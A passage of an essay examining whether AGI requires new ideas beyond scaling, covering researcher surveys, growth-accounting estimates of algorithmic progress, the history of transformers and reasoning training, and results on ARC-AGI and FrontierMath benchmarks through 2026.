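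Byrnes thinks that most of the difficulty comes before the new kind of AI looks impressive. A language model gains many abilities quickly by imitating human text, but the system Byrnes expects would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. By the time it could hold a conversation and do useful intellectual work, its developers would have overcome nearly every obstacle, and taking it beyond human level would require little further research. So there could be a long and unpredictable wait for the idea, followed by very fast progress.

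### Missing ideas and distant AGI

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both reject the same-recipe claim, but they expect the remaining research to proceed very differently. Even if ideas are missing, how far away AGI is depends on how many are missing, how long each takes to find, and whether people can look for them at the same time.

Benson-Tilsen suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several random events to happen one after another. Suppose that k ideas are missing, that researchers can begin looking for each only when they have found the one before, and that each takes m years on average. The chance of having them all within t years is then

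P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where x = t/m.

How soon the missing ideas are found depends heavily on how many there are and how long each takes. As an illustration with invented numbers, if one idea is missing and such ideas take ten years on average, the chance of finding it within ten years is 63 per cent. If three are missing and must be found one after another, the chance of finding them all in that time falls to 8 per cent. If each of the three takes only two years on average, the chance rises to 88 per cent.

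It also matters whether the ideas must be found in sequence. Suppose again that each of three ideas takes ten years on average, but that none depends on the others, so different groups can look for all three from the start. The chance of finding all three within ten years is then 25 per cent, about three times the chance when they must be found one after another.

Since nobody knows k, Benson-Tilsen proposed mixing several of these distributions and then adjusting for how many people will be doing original research. Someone who thought it equally likely that one idea or three ideas were missing, at ten years per idea, would average 63 per cent and 8 per cent to get about 36 per cent. His own median in 2023 was around 2075, though he gave it reluctantly and put little weight on it.

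### How many researchers think something is missing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, based its 2025 report on the future of AI research on the work of 24 experienced researchers and a survey of 475 AI researchers (AAAI, 2025; survey size from AIhub). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 per cent of those surveyed thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

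This is good evidence that doubts about the same-recipe claim were common, but weaker evidence against the same-family claim. The question was about scaling up current AI approaches in general, not just language models. A researcher who expected AGI to come from neural networks after two or three more changes in training could therefore reasonably have answered "unlikely", as could one who agreed with Benson-Tilsen. The 76 per cent figure also doesn't show how many ideas the respondents thought were missing, or how long they expected it would take to find them.

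Of the respondents, 67 per cent came from universities and 19 per cent from companies, so most did not work for the developers of the largest models. They might therefore have known less about recent progress, or been less biased towards an employer's product. They also answered before the systems of late 2025 and 2026 existed.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm is not enough for human-level AGI. They describe that paradigm as training a large transformer on human data, refining it in several further stages, freezing it, and then giving it time to reason and tools to use. They mainly discuss the path from AGI to systems more capable than large organisations of people, with new paradigms as one of four routes there, but their classification of new ideas is also useful for the stage before AGI.

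Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. They expect AGI to need some evolutions, such as much longer working memory, learning that continues after training and better decisions by agents in changing surroundings. Paradigm shifts are more drastic, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising it. Possible examples are networks that communicate in brief spikes, as brain cells do, and systems that begin with reinforcement learning instead of text prediction. Genewein and colleagues think that such shifts will probably come when researchers reach the limits of the current paradigm, and that nobody can forecast them well.

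A topic counts as an evolution in this scheme partly because a large community is already working on it with the biggest models. That makes progress more likely, but it doesn't indicate how difficult the problem is, since large communities have worked on some problems for decades.

Genewein and colleagues accept that some faults may need more than gradual improvement of current methods, especially faults that come from training on a large dataset collected in advance. For example, when a model learns to act from records of what other people did, the records usually omit what those people knew. The model can therefore copy a confident decision without the knowledge behind it, and may then treat its own guess as evidence that it knew. Such faults have become less severe in newer models, but the researchers don't know whether this will continue.

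According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel also named weaknesses in long-term planning, causal reasoning, and dealing with the physical world, as well as the lack of a structured memory for past episodes and the inability to learn continuously.

### Learning after training

Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters after training. The model can still use information in its context, the text it is given as input, but it loses that information once the text is gone. A new employee who learns in March that a client hates phone calls will still know this in June, whereas a frozen model can use that fact in June only if somebody has put a note about it in its context.

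Scaling does not obviously help a model learn after training ends, because a larger model's weights are still fixed at that point. Developers also cannot simply keep training it, because training a network on new material tends to erase some of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Developers can work around the problem without new theory by lengthening the context or having the model write notes and look them up later. Genewein and colleagues note that some people already count this as continual learning, even though the parameters never change. Demski expects models to do more and more of their conceptual work within the context.

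Benson-Tilsen doubts that even continual training would be enough if it resembled today's training. A person who learns a new fact may reshape an old concept to fit it, and can then apply the concept somewhere unexpected. He thinks a language model's concepts are fixed and partial, and that further training mostly adds more partial concepts from the new data. Tarleton replied that a clever way to train continuously might require little conceptual progress, and that if it learned less efficiently than people, developers might make up the difference with brute force.

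Tarleton's reply seems reasonable for many jobs. A system that needed a thousand examples where a person needs three could still learn a great deal if it had a thousand, but it would struggle in a new field where only three exist.

### Learning from few examples

Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Sutton's objection about learning Excel concerns this gap. Training a system on more data does not make it better at learning from small amounts of data.

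Benson-Tilsen's version of the objection is mainly that learning so slowly is a sign that the system lacks whatever lets people learn quickly, and that the same thing may also produce new insights. He notes that people may think he means AI research would take a machine far too much data or computing power. Extra computing power would answer that objection, but not his main one.

Demski used to hold a similar view. He thought that transformers could not represent human concepts properly and had to memorise many cases where a person would learn one general rule. He therefore expected transformers to fail in the BabyLM Challenge, and he changed his mind when they succeeded. He suspects that models use data inefficiently mainly because developers have found it easier to collect more, and he thinks that a large, well-funded effort might reach the level of GPT-4 or higher on human-scale data.

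His other reply is that current models may be too small to generalise well. He compares them to a parrot that has studied the whole internet, which might do well on textbook examples but generalise badly simply because its brain is too small.

The BabyLM results refute the strong claim that Demski used to believe, but they don't show how much the method can achieve. The point about size has a similar weakness, because larger models could keep learning more from each page and still need far more pages than a person.

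Around the start of 2025, Benson-Tilsen predicted that no system would soon match the language models of that time with 300 times less data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. He would not count a small model trained on the internal signals of a large one, because it would have benefited indirectly from the large model's data. His case doesn't rest only on data efficiency. If a model did learn that efficiently, he would be confused and somewhat more worried, but he wouldn't conclude that AGI was about to arrive.

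### Forming new concepts

Benson-Tilsen considers the ability to form concepts for oneself the most important gap. He thinks young children work out what a chair is largely on their own and attach the word to it afterwards. The concept only has to be new to the child. He says language models mostly take their concepts from people's writing.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. On this hypothesis, today's systems combine human concepts very well but can't go beyond them, and more text would not help because it would contain the same concepts.

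To get past the barrier, a system might have to form concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world. This would add serial time unrelated to computing, since the tests would have to wait for chemical reactions and biological processes to finish. Genewein and colleagues present this as an open question. They also think large groups of AI systems might become collectively superhuman even if the barrier held for each system.

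The thought experiment is less decisive than it first appears, because no person from before Newton's time could have reached general relativity alone either. Getting there took many people more than two centuries, with better instruments and experiments. A fair test would be whether a model can take one step of the kind that a good scientist takes.

Benson-Tilsen once proposed a test in which developers would remove everything about angular momentum (a measure of a body's rotation) from a model's training data. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about the concept. In 2023 he said that success would be surprising and impressive. Much later, Tarleton told him that he expected near-future reasoning models to pass. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wouldn't be very surprised if they did, and that the example had been confused.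 A concept like this has a long history, and it is unclear how much of the surrounding mathematics developers would also have to remove.

This retreat shows why the gap is hard to argue about. Demski cited an experiment in which researchers trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write out its code. He took this as a small sign that models can learn new concepts by induction. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models had only attached a label to something they already had. Demski compared this answer to "god-of-the-gaps" arguments, which treat whatever is still unexplained as fundamental. Benson-Tilsen complained that any task precise enough to serve as a test tends to be short and easy to mark, so success on it shows little about what he cares about.

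In a 2025 comment on the 2023 essay, Raemon questioned whether forming new concepts is a separate ability. On this view, creativity is mostly combining existing concepts, and clever people do it better because they have better concepts to work with and search among them more efficiently. On the same view, current models lack persistence over long projects and the habit of noticing when their own thinking has gone wrong, and training on a wide enough range of tasks might supply both. Demski similarly expects that a model trained on harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent abstractions as it works to keep improving.

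Benson-Tilsen eventually named some achievements that he did not expect soon, including an AI system that does insightful science by itself and one that comes up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as those of their colleagues. Genewein and colleagues note that by 2026 AI systems were producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer could check. But a proof can be correct and important without introducing a new concept, so mathematicians would have to read these manuscripts to decide whether they meet Benson-Tilsen's standard.

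## How much past progress came from scale and how much from new ideas

People who disagree about whether AGI needs new ideas also disagree about how much past progress came from scale. If nearly all of it did, more scale may be enough, but if much of it came from new ideas, AGI will probably take more of them. Several research groups have tried to measure how much each contributed with a version of growth accounting, which economists use to work out how much of a country's growth came from extra workers and machines, attributing the rest to better ways of using them.

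### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Researchers record the performance, training compute and release date of many models and fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and date. If later models do better than earlier ones with the same compute, researchers call the difference algorithmic progress. They usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given score falls each year.

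Suppose a 2024 model used 100 units of compute and scores 50, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the same recipe. A score of 60 would then take 1,000 units. In 2025, another developer reaches 60 with 200 units, a fifth of what the 2024 recipe would need. This developer also used twice as much compute as the first, so effective compute rose tenfold, which is worth 10 points. Doubling the compute contributed 3 of these points, and better algorithms contributed 7.

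This result depends heavily on the assumption that a tenfold increase adds 10 points. If it added only 5, the old recipe would have needed 10,000 units to reach 60, and the improvement would be fiftyfold. If it added 20, the old recipe would have needed 316 units, and the improvement would be 1.6-fold.

*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, points out that how much algorithms seem to contribute also depends on the score used to compare models. Early models can reach an easy score with somewhat more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little. But an early model might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

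### Why the estimates differ

For years, people who wanted a figure for language models mostly used the one from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on standard collections of text. Their equation was a scaling law in which algorithms make a model behave as if it were larger and had more data:

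L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β,

where N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)).

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, Y the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The other constants come from the fit. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better algorithms raise effective compute at the combined rate g + h. The best estimate is that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months.

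If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. The two factors multiply, so it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where compute accounts for 58 per cent of the total. Ho and colleagues also averaged each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added, and by this method they attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scaling.

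However, they never observed a 22,000-fold gain between any two models. Compute and algorithms improved together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's first author, later called this clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The researcher Parker Whitfill had argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

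Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and fitted

capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share a recipe, and only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Taken separately, the three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 for this factor, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. As in the invented example, the answer depends on the value of a tenfold increase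 in compute.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in December 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks how the smallest amount of training compute anyone had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. MIRI's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

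This is the rate at which developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up can be much easier than getting there first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT and took 3 per cent of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. The catch-up analysis also leaves out the compute that recent models use to reason at length before answering.

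Individual models can also distort the result. At one score level, the compute requirement appeared to fall almost 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3, which was trained with a very large amount of compute, reached that level first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, though algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Outliers don't explain the whole decline, because leaving out Grok 3 and one other high-compute model still gave a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 44-fold.

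The figures of 3 and 60 do not directly contradict each other. The lower one describes how efficiently models learned to predict text up to 2023. The higher one describes how little compute developers needed to match recent test results, with help from better data, existing models and new training stages. Neither measures the number of new ideas. Ho's best guess for all training is about 10-fold a year, but he noted that this would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

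### Better data

Much of the progress that compute can't explain may have come from better data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling this progress "algorithmic" is therefore misleading. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this explanation by training many small models from scratch, pairing published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public training datasets from the same years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, the improvement from better data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and the improvement from better recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

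The largest of these training runs used 10^19 operations, far fewer than leading models use. Patel and Han suspect that selecting data carefully matters more for small models, which have little room for useless material. They also think that compute savings understate the value of work on recipes. Training larger models can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on model design has gone into preventing this. A design change that prevents these problems may save little compute in a small run but make a large run possible.

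Selecting better text is a refinement, so if better data explains most of the remaining progress, the high estimates give little support to the view that AI has depended on frequent new insights.

Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm, reached a similar conclusion about recipes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimated that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, had probably improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggested that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and better use of the chips for 2.5. He chose these factors so that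 they would multiply to 600 and did not measure them separately.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold estimate. They trained small transformers with modern components replaced by older ones and measured how much more compute each model needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the components together achieved only 7.9-fold because their benefits overlapped.

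Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to a typical large compute budget of 2023 gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

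Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement that depended on scale, the 2022 revision of the scaling laws. Developers had been putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, when they should have increased the model and the data in equal proportion. This wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones, and correcting it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets. In their reconstruction, total progress was 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent improvements accounted for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

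The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size, so estimates of algorithmic progress depend on which one is the baseline. If developers switched from LSTMs to transformers and then only made their models larger, their algorithms would appear to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with the first transformers. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that one such series improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM and not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Some of the progress that earlier studies credited to a series of new ideas may therefore have come from scaling up one or two old ones.

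The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho pointed out that the researchers extrapolated their results by about five orders of magnitude to get these numbers. The researchers acknowledged that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale them. The comparison ends in 2023 and leaves out later training stages. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure than the figure of 352.

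### The intermediate position

Together these results support a position between the view that scaling is enough and the view that AGI must wait a long time for new insights. Ideas matter, but many of the valuable ones help only at scale, and researchers find them through experiments that need compute, so ideas arrive roughly as fast as compute grows. The estimates for 2012 to 2023 fit this pattern, since compute doubled about every six months while the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

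The 2022 correction shows how this can happen. Byrnes suggests that nobody made it earlier because the error hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Once it mattered, researchers found the error fairly soon. Ho similarly argues that human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Somebody could have thought of these methods then, but would have struggled to show that they worked.

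A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that if the price of computation had stayed fixed, most of the innovations would never have happened, however clever the researchers were. In the commenter's view, a shortage of compute pushes people towards small hand-made adjustments that don't last, and prevents the trial and error that produces the real advances. Researchers later write up those advances as if they had reasoned their way to them, the commenter said.

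The fact that compute and ideas grew together doesn't prove this, because money, researchers and public interest also grew over the same years, and any of them could have produced more ideas. Ho also noted that capabilities had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which he thought was probably due to better data. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its leading models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for 18 months. The improvements came from later training stages, but scale still contributed, since the compute used for reinforcement learning grew a great deal.

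If ideas and compute can substitute for each other, we can convert the value of an idea into years of scaling. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models, so a 352-fold advantage is worth about 4.2 years of growth. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute, which is worth 1.6 years at that rate. On this view, missing an idea of this size would delay progress by a few years but not stop it.

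Benson-Tilsen, however, thinks current systems may lack a different kind of idea, one that no feasible amount of compute would replace. Growth accounting can't detect such an idea in advance, because it measures how much less compute an existing ability now requires, and there is no earlier requirement to compare if no model has the ability yet. The accounts therefore give good evidence about how developers improved language models, but much weaker evidence about whether the same kind of improvement will continue all the way to AGI.

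### The main steps since 2017

The accounts also leave out changes that made models more useful without making training cheaper. Byrnes counts human feedback, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and long reasoning among these. These and the transformer are the main changes of method since 2017, and their history gives another way to judge how much serial research the field has needed.

| Step | First publication | Start of wide use | What it had to wait for |
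|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 2018–2019 | Little, since its main parts existed |
| Human feedback | June 2017 | November 2022 | Models whose answers were worth comparing |
| Long reasoning at run time | January 2022 | September 2024 | Large models, and training that rewards good reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | March 2022 (early form, for language models) | September 2024 | Models that sometimes solve the tasks |

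The transformer has the best claim to be an insight. Researchers had used attention, which lets a network weigh the relevant parts of a text, in translation systems since 2014. The transformer dropped word-by-word reading and relied on attention throughout, so a network could process all the words of a training text at once. One could equally call this a clever rearrangement of known parts, and it revealed little about how intelligence works. It spread quickly because it was immediately useful and suited existing chips.

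Training on human feedback took about five years to reach wide use. In 2017, Christiano and several colleagues published a method that they applied to simulated robots and video games. People compared pairs of short video clips, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and the system trained on those predictions. The idea that a system can learn its objective from people's judgements was new in important respects. Applying it to a chatbot several years later was mostly refinement, once language models could write answers worth judging.

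Long reasoning began as a way of writing prompts. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solved more problems when the examples in the prompt included worked steps. This helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, so anyone who had tried it on GPT-2 would probably have given up. Two months later Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own successful reasoning. This was an early use in language models of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which developers had already applied to games for years.

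Such training can begin only when the model already succeeds some of the time. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will succeed about six times in 64, which gives the training successes to reinforce, but a model that solves it once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail all 64. The method therefore became practical only once pretrained models improved, even though the principle was old. By 2025 it was standard at the frontier. Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a new record on their capability scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and they described the change as a paradigm shift.

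They also found that the pace of progress had almost doubled, but their best estimate for when this started was April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model came out. Their method also had an average false alarm rate of 38 per cent on simulated data that contained no acceleration. The new training probably helped, but the timing is only weak evidence of how much.

Not every step depended on the one before it. The papers on reasoning appeared before ChatGPT made human feedback famous, and training on reasoning does not depend on human feedback. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained to reason by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without a human feedback stage. The easiest dependence to defend is that training on reasoning required large pretrained models, which required an efficient network design. Getting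 from that design to training on reasoning took about seven years, and much of that time went into building larger models.

How far this history supports prosaic AGI depends on which claim we test. It counts against the same-recipe claim that somebody might have made in 2017, because simply enlarging an LSTM would have been a much worse plan. It also counts against the 2020 version, since developers needed more than pretraining on more text to get from GPT-3 to reasoning models. Today's version includes all four steps in the recipe, so this history can't test whether that recipe is enough.

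All four steps fit the same-family claim. The fit is meaningful because the family wasn't defined only after people saw what worked. Christiano's 2016 sketch already included large networks with attention and memory, and reinforcement learning was well established. The history also supports the no-new-understanding claim, since developers made these advances without a theory of general intelligence. Critics and defenders can agree on the dates and still disagree about whether the transformer or learning from human judgements was an insight or an ordinary engineering idea. They also disagree about what the next necessary step will be like, and four successful steps of one kind are only modest evidence that no other kind will be needed.

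## Whether the predicted limits of current methods have held

One way to judge the next step is to check whether current methods stalled where people predicted they would. A predicted limit that went away without a new idea supports prosaic AGI, while one that stayed, or went away only after someone found a new idea, supports the critics.

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that scaling was producing diminishing returns. OpenAI's next large model had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The reports were roughly right about pretraining, but AI as a whole kept improving because of reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced two months earlier. This counts against the same-recipe claim of the time but not against the same-family claim.

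### Puzzles that more data should not solve

François Chollet made a more precise prediction and built a test for it. He published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. People take about 30 seconds on average and need only basic notions such as objects and symmetry.

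The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why larger language models were not expected to solve these tasks. Each task has its own rule, so a model can't recall the answer from its training, and each provides too few examples for the statistical learning that language models rely on.

Chollet's prediction held for five years. On ARC-AGI, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, although simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules could reach up to 50 per cent. In December 2024, Chollet reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing.

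Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, but he didn't think it refuted his view. He argued that adding compute could not have got GPT-4 to such a score, and that "further progress is about new ideas". Later results support the first claim. In 2026 the foundation found that even the newest language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason at length before answering.

His prediction about pretraining therefore held, and developers overcame the limit by adding reasoning. Chollet counts that as a new idea, while someone who holds the same-family claim would call it another training stage. Neither could check how o3 worked, because OpenAI had not published it. Chollet said he was speculating when he described it as a search through possible chains of reasoning. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested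 a version without that training.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules take more steps, and people need about five minutes per task. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a typical individual solves 60 per cent of the tasks. Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30 per cent even with a lot of compute. His forecast was only about o3, and later models scored far higher, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reaching 90.4 per cent by July 2026.

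The foundation suspects that this overstates how well the models handle new problems. Because a computer can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the successes, perhaps millions of times. The training data will then include many puzzles much like those in the private test. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC numbering of colours in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC. It couldn't tell whether the developers had trained on such material deliberately.

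### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the test-taker plays small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the test-taker has to try things, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

The score depends on how many actions this takes. If h is the number of actions that a fairly good first-time human player needed for a level, and a is the number the AI needed, the AI's score for the level is

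S = (h / a)²,

with a cap for an AI that does much better than the human. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a level that the AI does not finish counts as zero. The foundation stops a run at five times the human figure, so even the slowest completion of a level earns about 4 per cent. A total below 1 per cent means that a model completed very little.

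Every leading model was at that level at the launch. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, and Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the line on the chart were extended, models would master the benchmark by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent later that month. In early September, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

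### Astra's two scores

Astra has a second, more famous score of 99.9 per cent. Both scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which used two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's context. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

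| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already found this effect in a weaker model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on these games. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games means that some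 people finished each one, not that a typical person would score 100 per cent.

The same trained model produced both of Astra's scores, so its parameters already held what it needed to work out these games. With the standard harness, it mainly lacked a good enough record of its earlier observations and reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites Astra's score of 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to none. Astra should produce little hidden reasoning to keep at that setting, so a fuller record of the game probably explains much of the gain.

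Neither setting gives the model any information about the puzzles. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any user can turn on, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. Opus 4.6 had earlier scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a harness that researchers built, but it scored 0 per cent on another game with or without the harness. Much of the high score came from the researchers' strategies. Keeping a record is ordinary engineering, so if it is enough to close the remaining gap of 37 points, that supports the same-family claim.

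The lower score is still informative, because the standard harness tests whether a model can identify on its own what will be worth remembering. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions, though a person who forgot everything but their own notes after each move would presumably also do worse. The lower score is also the right one for comparing models. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8, but many people compare Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which did not come from that harness.

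ARC Prize had also predicted that AI systems would keep needing many more actions than people, even when they won. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It kept track of the games in a compact notation that it invented as it played, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This is at least a small case of forming a useful representation of something unfamiliar.

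It is less clear how much of the progress would carry over to other kinds of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor in one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove it, and they concern Opus 5, not Astra. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

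### New mathematics

Mathematics has the advantage that a correct proof is correct however the model found it. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, had seen some of them. Creative Collaboration's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024) reported that he expected solving them in the near term to basically require a real expert, or else a semi-expert such as a graduate student, perhaps working with an AI and algebra software.

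Epoch AI added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of it. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems. Astra solved 42 of the 43 (97.6 per cent), and then the last problem that no AI had solved. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tao's expectation had held for less than two years. But the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers, so solving them is better evidence that a model can handle difficult problems than that it can do original work.

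Testing originality requires problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture by itself in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68 (3 per cent).

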